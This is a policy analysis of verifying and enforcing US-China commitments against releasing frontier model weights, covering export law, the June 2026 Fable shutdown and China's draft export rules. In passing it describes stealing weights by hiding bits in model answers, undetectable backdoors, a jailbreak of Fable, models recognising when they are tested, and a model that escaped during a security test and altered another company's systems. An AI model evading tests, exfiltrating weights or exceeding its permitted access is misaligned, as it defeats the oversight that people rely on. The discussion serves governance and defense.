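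How much this matters depends on the limit. A run of *C* operations on *n* chips, each doing *r* operations a second, takes *C*/(*nr*) seconds. With *r* at 4 × 10¹⁴, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about four years to match the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train xAI's Grok 4. A limit close to the frontier is therefore much easier to verify than the one Scher and colleagues propose. But it would not stay adequate for long if, as an estimate they cite suggests, the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

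People may reveal a secret project that isn't detected from its buildings. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the most effective ways to find secret projects. He suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects. Relying on people works best while secret projects need many of them, but AI systems already do a growing share of AI research and are unlikely to report a secret project.

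The ratings below draw mainly on Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and on Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and filming declared chips | Could start now, with access | Covers only declared chips |
| Rerunning declared work | Needs more research | Both sides must trust the same data center |
| Power meters and network taps | Early pilots | A determined operator could probably get around them |
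| Security features in chips | Some exist | Current chips may not withstand attacks by states |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could start with little preparation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Satellites and intelligence | Already in use | May miss small or well-hidden sites |

The technical methods are some years away. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states cannot verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Some of that work has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's own pilot, which records network traffic and recomputes results on a rack of only dozens of Nvidia chips. It also describes a project by the startup Lucid Computing, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and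 publishes its failures and successes. Both companies want to build these systems, so they have reason to be optimistic. As recently as November 24, a group of Chinese and Western scholars wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries would require further research and testing.

### Noticing a release is easy, but stopping it is not

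The two governments would need almost none of this equipment to detect an ordinary breach of a promise not to publish. A developer that publishes a model wants people to use it, so it puts its name on the model and announces the release, and both governments would know the same day.

The two sides might still disagree about whether the model was above the limit. If the limit were a score on a hacking test, each side could run the test, but the results would depend on the software around the model and how much time it was given. If the limit were an amount of computing power used in training, the weights alone would not be enough to check it. Anyone can count the weights in a published file, but calculating the computing power also requires the number of training tokens, which only the developer knows for certain.

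Releasing weights can't be undone, even if nobody disputes that the release broke a promise. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats this as the reason that every step before a release matters so much. Some computer scientists have looked for ways to publish weights while keeping control over their use. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examined a prominent scheme, TaylorMLP, and found ways to extract the weights it was supposed to protect.

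The two promises therefore differ in what it takes to deter a breach. Suppose a government expects to gain *G* from a breach and to incur a penalty of *F* if others catch it. Inspectors who discover secret training early can stop the run, so the government loses the gain and incurs the penalty. If they do this with probability *d*, the breach is worth (1 − *d*)*G* − *dF* on average, which is negative when *d* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *F*).

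A government that publishes weights keeps its gain, *G*, even if it is caught. If others can prove its responsibility with probability *a*, and the penalty is *F*, the breach is worth *G* − *aF*, so deterring it requires *a* to be greater than *G*/*F*. When the penalty is twice the gain, inspectors need to stop more than a third of secret runs, while others need to prove responsibility for more than half of publications. When the penalty is only half the gain, stopping just over two thirds of secret runs is still enough, but publication can't be deterred even if responsibility is always proved, because *a* would have to be greater than 2 and a probability can't exceed 1.

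A promise not to release weights therefore depends heavily on large penalties. The most obvious penalty, publishing a model in return, would add to the misuse that both sides wanted to prevent. Suspending chip sales or market access would do less damage, but the governments would have to agree on the penalty beforehand, and each would have to believe that the other would carry it out.

Inspectors could try to prevent a release by guarding the weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep a model's weights inside a data center, which inspectors would then monitor closely. Limiting outgoing data could help. If a site could send out only one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to leave, even if the site sent nothing else. But someone could carry the same files out on an external drive. Companies also move weights between sites and keep backups,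 so inspectors would need to know about every copy.

This kind of guarding works against thieves and disloyal employees, who act against the developer's wishes. It does much less against a developer that wants to publish the weights, or is ordered to by its government, unless the other country's inspectors control what leaves the data center. Washington would be reluctant to allow Chinese inspectors inside Anthropic's data centers, and Beijing would be reluctant to allow Americans at DeepSeek. Harack and colleagues describe this as a general tension in verification, because the openness that proves compliance can make a state less secure.

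### Four breaches that a government could deny

The deterrence calculation assumes that responsibility for a publication is usually clear, but responsibility would often be unclear if the files appeared without the developer's name.

The simplest case is an anonymous leak. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta had started sharing them with approved researchers. The files were clearly Meta's, but they did not reveal who had posted them. Under a treaty, the US government could blame such a leak on one disobedient person, and the Chinese government could not easily check whether that was true. Whistleblowers are less useful here than in cases of secret training, because one person can leak weights in an afternoon.

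Model fingerprinting could at least establish where leaked files came from. The most basic fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes completely if even one bit of the file does. Developers could deposit the hashes of their most capable models with inspectors without revealing the weights. If a leaked file produced the same hash, its origin would be practically certain. But compressing or retraining a model changes its hash, so inspectors would also need fingerprints that survive such changes. They could measure how similar the leaked weights are to the originals, or compare how the two models answer a set of secret, unusual questions. Harack and colleagues list a model registry and a way to attest to a model's fingerprint among further mechanisms that might help.

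Developers can also mark each copy by changing a few weights so slightly that the model's performance stays the same. Investigators could then trace a leaked copy to the server or customer that had held it. The mark wouldn't show whether a government ordered the leak, and a skilled leaker who suspected a mark could retrain the model to make it harder to detect. For stronger evidence, inspectors would have to compare the leaked weights with the originals, which the accused developer holds. An agreement could require developers to allow this comparison in a secure room and treat a refusal as a breach.

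Theft is harder to deal with, because the country whose model appears online may be the victim. A criminal group or a third government could steal a closed American model and publish it, and the United States would appear to have broken its promise. Scher expects company security to fail against well-resourced states. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies one method of theft, in which an attacker who controls a server hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. At one hidden bit per token, stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take eight trillion tokens. A checker can look for answers that differ from what the model should have produced, after allowing for small random differences between machines. After testing open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues concluded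 that strong protection adds little cost. However, this check would not stop other kinds of theft, such as an employee copying the weights onto a drive.

Better security also makes it easier to judge a state's denial that it released a model. A state could promise not to publish its most dangerous models and to protect them to an agreed standard. Inspectors could check the security before any leak, and a state whose developer had ignored the standard could not excuse a leak by blaming thieves. This would also discourage governments from deliberately leaving models easy to steal.

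The alert system that the two governments are setting up could also help. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the plan covers AI incidents that threaten national security. A government that reported a theft before the files appeared would be more believable than one that explained afterward. It could also share the stolen model's fingerprint so that hosting sites could block copies. But accusations of AI theft already strain relations between the two countries, so Beijing might well take an American report of stolen weights as another accusation.

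Publication by a foreign subsidiary is more a legal problem than a technical one. A Chinese developer could send weights to a subsidiary in Singapore, which could publish them under its own name. The source would be obvious, but Beijing could say that its promise didn't cover a foreign company. American companies could use their foreign subsidiaries in the same way. A careful agreement would make each state responsible for models trained by its companies or on its territory, wherever they were published, and would require developers to report any transfer of weights abroad. It would still miss employees who left to start an independent company abroad, unless they took the weights with them.

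In the last case, a developer publishes a model just below the limit, which is permitted, and someone else trains it further until it exceeds the limit. Z.ai's gains between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 show how much a model can improve in a few months. Fingerprinting could show that the new model descends from the old one, but that alone would not put the original developer at fault. Modified copies are also very common. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained.

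No company could safely publish a model if it were responsible for every version that others later made. But if it had no responsibility for later versions, it could publish a model just under the limit and quietly pay an outside group to train it past the limit. A workable rule would require the developer to test, before release, how the model behaves after the kind of extra training that others are likely to do. The developer would be responsible for later versions if it skipped those tests or helped the outside group. Proving that it helped would take an ordinary investigation of payments and staff, but neither government is likely to open its companies' accounts to the other.

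### What inspecting an open model can prove

In The Wire China, Loke and Casper argue for starting with open-weight models because anyone can inspect them, and conclude that "no blind trust or specialized infrastructure between countries is needed." They are thinking mainly of standards for the models that developers do publish, so their conclusion need not conflict with the difficulties above.

For that purpose, they are largely right. If the US government said that a Chinese model had failed an agreed test, researchers in China, France or Brazil could repeat the test on the same weights. They could also try removing the model's safeguards, or check whether it contained information that its developer claimed to have left out. Someone testing a closed model through an API cannot be sure that the developer won't switch versions the next day. With an open model, anyone can compare the hash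 of the published file with that of the file testers approved. For closed models, Scher and Thiergart think secure chips could show that the tested model is the one in use, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by states.

Published weights can also provide clues about hidden training. One of Scher's 28 methods is to test models for capabilities they should not have if their developers had followed the rules. If a company allowed to train only small models released one that matched the frontier, inspectors would want to know how it had done so. Scher warns that such a result would not prove a violation, because nobody can predict precisely what a given amount of training will produce, and models can increasingly recognize when they are being tested. A government that wanted to hide its training would also have good reason not to publish the resulting model.

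Even so, having the weights does not mean understanding them. *ServeGuard* (2026), a paper about checking weights that one organization supplies to another, notes that people cannot read weights as they can read source code. It also cites proofs that, under certain mathematical assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no examination of the weights could detect. A backdoor is a hidden behavior triggered by a secret input. Testing is also limited, because a tester who gets a model to build a working attack has shown that it can, but one who fails may only have used the wrong method. Public inspection is therefore better at showing that a model breaks a standard than at showing that it meets one.

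The public can inspect a model's weights only after they are published, so a test that could stop a release has to happen while the developer still holds the only copies. The other government would then have to trust the testers or have secure access to an unreleased model, which is the kind of arrangement Loke and Casper hope to avoid. To reduce the need for trust, each government could test its own developers' models before release, and the other could repeat the tests afterward. If a government approved a dangerous model, the repeated tests would reveal it, and the other government would trust its later approvals less. But by then the dangerous model would already have been released.

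Inspecting published models doesn't reveal what a developer has kept back. If Chinese companies published ten harmless models this year, American researchers could examine all ten without learning whether an eleventh existed or whether anyone planned to release it. To find out, they would need the chip counts, data-center visits and informants described earlier. Verifying a non-release commitment in advance would therefore require much of the same access as verifying a limit on training, and even then someone could publish the weights between visits.

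## Could Washington stop American developers from releasing weights?

Inspectors might be able to tell Beijing whether Washington was keeping a promise, but Washington would also need the legal power to keep it. No current federal rule requires American companies to get permission before publishing a model's weights. The government first used export controls to cut off access to AI models in June 2026, and it could probably use them to delay a particular release. A lasting rule for every developer would almost certainly need an act of Congress, and courts would have to decide whether publishing weights counts as free speech.

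### Export law and its exception for published material

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses, which it does through the Export Administration Regulations. The department can put an item on a public list, so that anyone sending it to certain countries needs a license. It can also restrict unlisted items because of who will receive them or how they will be used. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) reports that the department has listed very little AI software, all of it specialized and closed.

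The Commerce Department can impose a license requirement on a company immediately, without consulting the public first, by sending it an "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department has already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

An export in this sense doesn't have to cross a border. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in its own office, the regulations treat that as an export to China, known as a deemed export. Letting a foreigner have a model's weights would probably count, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

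Publishing the weights is different because § 734.7 of the regulations, the published exclusion, removes most software and technology from the regulations' scope once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on an open website is enough. A developer could therefore argue that Commerce lost authority over its weights as soon as anyone could download them. Commerce could reply that the weights were still private when the developer uploaded them to a site open to foreigners, so the upload was an unlicensed export. No court has decided which argument holds for model weights.

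Commerce could avoid the argument by narrowing the exclusion, as it has done before. Some published encryption software is still subject to the regulations, and so are files for making guns on a 3D printer, even when they are posted online. Commerce could easily write a similar exception for the weights of very capable models, but it would be harder to defend in court.

The Biden administration chose not to restrict the release of open weights. In January 2025, in its last days, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips but also created a control on model weights, numbered 4E091. The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but it exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from the control. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce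 Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says the rule exempted open weights because they can't be contained once published.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Lawyers disagree about whether 4E091 is gone or, as Reddie describes it, still in the regulations but unenforced. In practice, no developer needs a license under it.

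The 2018 act also makes it hard to justify a control on American open weights alone. According to Cremean, before Commerce lists an emerging technology, it has to consider whether foreigners are also developing it, how the control would affect American development, and whether the control would actually slow the technology's spread abroad. As long as Moonshot and Z.ai publish models close to the frontier, a control that binds only Americans does badly on all three. An agreement with Beijing would strengthen the case for a control considerably, because the best foreign substitutes would also stop appearing.

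### The June 2026 orders

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on frontier models. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Reddie reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

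The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, speaking for the government's side, said it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

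Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license for any export or transfer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license, but did not mention Fable. On June 30 Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic restored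 access to Fable worldwide. MacCarthy and Schonander describe Mythos 5 as still reserved for approved American users. If they and Miller are both right, the license requirement has ended and those limits now depend on an arrangement between Anthropic and the government.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the legal basis. The June 12 letter cited § 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited § 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets Commerce require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

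Most of the legal criticism concerns whether using a model is an export. Export controls have long covered code sent over the internet, but a Fable customer receives only answers, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

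One argument for the government is that a foreign rival can train its own model on Fable's responses, so heavy use might transfer part of the technology. Rozenshtein adds that a response could itself be controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyber weapon. He considers the government's legal theory plausible but doubts that it justifies cutting off every foreigner when only some responses are dangerous. The second provision Commerce cited fits even less well, because it concerns particular countries' intelligence services, and the letter also covered foreigners with no connection to those services.

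Critics also objected to how the government had acted. CEPA, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the American and British governments had both tested Fable before its release, yet Commerce shut it down within a day of a company's complaint, using a tool meant for foreign adversaries. R Street Institute asked whether officials could now switch off any American model whenever someone found a flaw in it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law with a fair and transparent process.

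### The lawsuit and the courts

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. The American company has developers in Canada and had built its product on Fable, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, and that Fable was informational material, which a separate emergency-powers law protects from presidential control.

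No ruling has been made public as of early December. Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, so the government can ask for dismissal on the grounds that there is no longer an order to block. The main questions may therefore stay unresolved until Commerce sends another letter.

If a court does reach them, the government would start with an advantage, because judges usually defer to export-control decisions, according to Cremean. A separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests that this deference is strong but limited. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California ruled that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing them. In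 September, a divided appeals court in Washington heard a narrower case and accepted national security as a reason to exclude Claude, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. A president who wanted to block an open release would have a stronger case if he or she gave a security reason and did not insult the developer.

### What the case leaves open for published weights

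The June orders show that Washington can shut off a closed American model in an afternoon, even with a weak legal argument, because the developer has the only copies and is likely to comply before contesting the order.

The legal argument for export controls would be stronger against an open release. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. Commerce would not have to show that chatting with a model is an export, since a foreigner who downloads the weights receives the whole model. But it would have to overcome the exclusion for published technology, which did not protect Anthropic because Anthropic had published nothing.

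Washington would also have to act before the weights are published. The letter arrived three days after Fable's release, which was soon enough to withdraw a closed model but would have been too late to recall published weights. Officials would need to know about a model while it is still private, and no federal law requires developers to tell them.

An order that bound only Americans would also have limited effect while Chinese developers kept releasing weights. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that Z.ai and Moonshot both released open models at about the time of the ban.

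### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from restricting freedom of speech. The closest precedents for model weights are two court cases from the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption software.

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. A district court agreed with him that source code, the text programmers write, is speech. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states also ruled for Bernstein, but its decision covered only source code, not object code, the version that a computer runs and people can hardly read. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. Courts may therefore find the *Bernstein* opinion persuasive, but they don't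 have to follow it.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the license rules were constitutional.

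Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that weights are probably not protected. They compare weights to object code, because the numbers are instructions for a machine and people don't discuss them individually. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, however, because engineers write them, read them and teach them to students.

A developer would have some good replies. Researchers study, compare and edit weights to learn how models work, and companies often publish weights with a paper, as Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle. A model's output is also mostly language, and the Supreme Court has recognized a right to receive speech as well as to produce it. These arguments are probably stronger for a university laboratory than for a company releasing a product. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech, so Mark and Scher advise legislators to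 write the law on the assumption that courts will protect AI strongly.

If weights are speech, an order not to publish them is a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. Courts almost never allow an outright ban of this kind. Under a standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government has to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, a judge did block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information. An order against an American open model could end the same way if a developer abroad released a comparable one.

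Courts are more tolerant of licensing, where a developer may publish once it meets certain conditions. Mark and Scher list the safeguards such a system needs if it affects speech: clear standards, quick decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The letter to Anthropic had no published standard and no deadline. If Commerce used a similar letter to stop an open release, and a court found that weights were speech, the order would probably fail.

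A license requirement's chances in court would also depend on what it tests. Judges are less strict with rules that apply regardless of a speaker's message. A test of whether a model can break into a network looks like a rule about function, while a test of whether it will explain how to make a pathogen looks more like a rule about content. The government would have to draft a content rule narrowly and justify it with a compelling reason.

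Mark and Scher think that even this rule could survive. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar an American group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organizations, without proof that those organizations were about to attack the United States. The comparison is strained, because that law covered help given to particular groups, whereas a developer who publishes weights gives them to everyone. A closer case is one from 2015, in which a federal court in Texas refused to suspend restrictions on posting files for making guns at home online.

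A narrow licensing law seems likely to survive a First Amendment challenge, while a total ban on open weights would be at serious risk of being struck down. Mark and Scher see a larger problem in administrative law. Courts expect Congress to give an agency clear authority before it decides a question of great economic and political importance, so a licensing system for AI would need a new statute. Even with that statute, they warn, an agency following the usual procedures might write its rules too slowly to keep up with the models. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on AI, so his doubts about the available powers deserve some weight.

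### The federal review and the ban on Chinese models

The administration has so far moved away from controlling open weights. The voluntary review that followed the June executive order apparently excludes them, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), which attributes the exclusion to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of small technology companies. Officials have published little about the program, and there is no public sign that they have changed this exclusion since August.

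The exemption gives developers an odd incentive to publish weights. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would exempt it from the review under the reported policy.

MacCarthy wants Congress to make the review mandatory and include open models. If a model failed, the government could bar American sites from distributing it and American cloud companies from running it. He accepts that this would not apply to offshore hosts, and sees cooperation with China as the solution.

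The campaign that won the exemption began as a defense against a possible ban on Chinese open models. In 2025, Commerce considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Americans need a license to export to companies on that list. In July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, officials discussed security warnings and limits on government purchasing as alternatives to a ban. By August the administration had floated a ban, KrASIA reported, but large and small American technology companies opposed it. Analysts expected no action before Xi's visit in September.

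Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that none had followed by mid-October. The latest proposal is milder. Officials have discussed making American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). This would apply to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The sources, who spoke to Reuters in November, did not make clear whether the idea was gaining support.

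A ban on Chinese models would restrict what Americans use but not what they publish, so it would not help Washington keep a promise about American models. It might help Washington negotiate with China. MacCarthy argues that Chinese developers would have a reason to cooperate if every model had to pass the same safety review to enter the American market. Washington currently exempts Chinese models from the review and asks for nothing in return.

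### What could a president promise Beijing?

A president could make the promise on executive authority alone, ask Congress for a statute, or submit a treaty to the Senate.

| Form of promise | What it needs | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order or Commerce letter | Authority under existing law | This president or the next withdraws it, or a court blocks it |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress, and usually 60 votes in the Senate | Congress repeals it, a court strikes it down, or a president doesn't enforce it |
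| Treaty | Two thirds of the Senate, and probably a statute to bind companies | A president withdraws, or Congress passes a conflicting law |

Executive action is the fastest option and the least durable. Commerce's letter took effect within hours and lasted 18 days. The control on model weights lasted four months before the next administration abandoned it. A promise by Trump could expire with his term in January 2029, or earlier if he changed his mind. He could credibly offer to have Commerce review specific American models before release and block dangerous ones by letter, if developers gave notice. A permanent ban on open weights would not be a credible offer, because he probably lacks the authority to impose one and it would contradict his own policy of promoting open models.

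A statute could solve several of these problems at once. Congress could require developers to notify the government before publishing a very capable model, define the release threshold, narrow the published exclusion and guarantee a quick appeal. The law would not expire unless Congress set an expiry date. Passing it would be slow. The remote-access bill passed the House in January, but in mid-November *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) still described it only as having passed the House. Commerce issued its own rule on remote access to advanced chips that month, but the rule does not cover access to models.

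Beijing also has a recent reason to doubt that a president will enforce a statute. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose access to the US market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing it. That delay benefited China, but a president could also put off enforcing a law against publishing weights, to China's detriment.

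A treaty would be the most solemn commitment and the hardest to get, since 67 senators would have to support an agreement with China that restricted American companies. It would not override the First Amendment, so it could not make an unconstitutional licensing system lawful. The United States could also withdraw, as it did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002 after giving the six months' notice that the treaty required. Open models trail closed ones by roughly six months, so a similar notice period would give China time to prepare its own releases before American developers were free to publish.

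## Could Beijing stop Chinese developers from releasing weights?

Beijing could almost certainly stop Chinese developers from releasing weights, but so far it has chosen not to. Webster writes that the Chinese government can stop a release "through legal or other means", and infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see them as an unacceptable risk. In October 2026 the government proposed export rules that would require developers to get a license before publishing their strongest models. It plans to grant these licenses almost automatically, but it could start refusing them without passing a new law.

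### What might change Beijing's mind

In July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must encourage open source. In the same speech, he called for "security and controllability" and ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Some observers took his support for open source as final, but because of those other remarks, Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness with security.

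Webster takes a pathogen made with AI's help more seriously than political dissent as a danger that might tip that balance. Dissidents would struggle even to run the best open models, which can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to work at full capacity.

Cyberattacks are the hardest case to judge. Webster points out that China was already very vulnerable to American spying and sabotage, so a better hacking model changes a danger officials have long lived with. A model also needs capable users. Mythos found its vulnerabilities with the help of a team of security experts and Anthropic's computing power. Officials might therefore ask whether any group has the skill, money and motive to attack China and lacks only a better open model.

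Webster wrote that in August. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported AI-assisted attacks that suggest attackers need less skill than he assumed. Good defenses would have stopped nearly all of these attacks, so they may not alarm Beijing, but a successful attack on a Chinese bank or power company probably would.

### The October draft

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to their catalogue of those that companies may export only with permission or not at all. According to the commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026), 23 are in AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power.

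The catalogue has two classes, prohibited and restricted. Companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances, while restricted ones go through a review governed by other laws, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation of the previous version. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026), an interview published by the state broadcaster's CCTV News, a ministry spokesperson said that 14 of the 40 technologies across all three fields would be prohibited and 26 restricted.

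| Technology or activity | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited |
| AI technology for generating and varying malicious code | Prohibited |
| Advanced agents built mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work | Prohibited |
| Large models trained on "important data" | Restricted |
| The largest or most capable models | Restricted |
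| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Publishing AI technology as open source | Automatic license |
| Running a restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic license possible |
| Serving foreign users through an API, app or website | Outside the rules |
| Technology that is already public | Outside the rules |

"Core data" is the most sensitive category in Chinese data law and covers information that bears on national security. "Important data" is the next most sensitive category.

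The spokesperson described the automatic license with a phrase that means roughly "report it and it can go". The license presumably applies only to restricted technologies, since no license can permit a prohibited export. An American developer can argue that its weights fall outside export law as soon as it posts them, but the Chinese ministry treats open-sourcing itself as a kind of export. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) points out that the exemption for public technology doesn't cover new releases.

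Most of this is still a proposal, but a registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they export any technology on the list. This applies when they transfer ownership, license the technology for use abroad or come under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry designates by notice. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is covered. When they register, they must tell the ministry the recipient, country, intended use and price. These requirements suit a sale better than an open release, which has no particular buyer and usually no price.

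Registration gives Chinese officials advance notice of a release, which no federal law gives their American counterparts. It is not a license, though, and the ministry has no stated power under the announcement to refuse a registration.

Two developers registered within a week. On October 22, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. Upstream News (上游新闻) reposted the article as *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). The next day MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered some of its models, according to Token Runner. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) and *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) both presented the registrations as a form of clearance. That overstates what the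 law required of the companies, although a developer may well feel safer once the ministry has accepted its form.

The public could comment on the draft until November 15. As of early December, no final catalogue appears to have followed, so registration is probably still the only part in force.

### Which models are above the line?

A large model would be restricted if its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it, if it had at least two trillion parameters (another word for weights), or if it ranked in the world's top ten. According to Token Runner, the ranking would be based on mainstream public tests at the time of export.

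Some posts online gave the computing limit as "10e26", which in computer notation means 10 × 10²⁶, or 10²⁷. Yuyuan Tantian, Token Runner and Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, all give 10²⁶. The difference matters because xAI used about five times the lower figure to train Grok 4, but only about half the higher one.

The Biden administration's January 2025 control on model weights also used the lower figure. Four months later, the Chinese think tank CCID (赛迪智库) published a translation, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), which it hoped would help Chinese government departments. It is not publicly known whether the drafters took their number from it.

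The ministry has not named any models. Rong says Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong counts it among the world's top ten models, so it would be restricted anyway. The versions of K3, Qwen3.8-Max and V4-Pro that are already public would be exempt, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption would not cover it.

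The computing limit probably catches few Chinese open models on its own. Many large models, like K3, use only some of their weights for each token. At six operations per weight used, a model that used 50 billion weights at a time would reach the limit only after

10²⁶ / (6 × 5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or about 330 trillion. Alibaba reported training Qwen3, its 2025 family of models, on 36 trillion. Size and ranking would therefore do most of the work.

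GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own, but at 743 billion weights it is far below the size limit. The ministry could still restrict it as a top-ten model if it ranked that high on the tests the ministry chose. The ministry could also classify the model's hacking skills under the entry for vulnerability discovery, or even under the prohibited entry for malicious code. How broadly officials read those two entries could matter more to Z.ai than the size of its next model.

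### From an automatic license to a refusal

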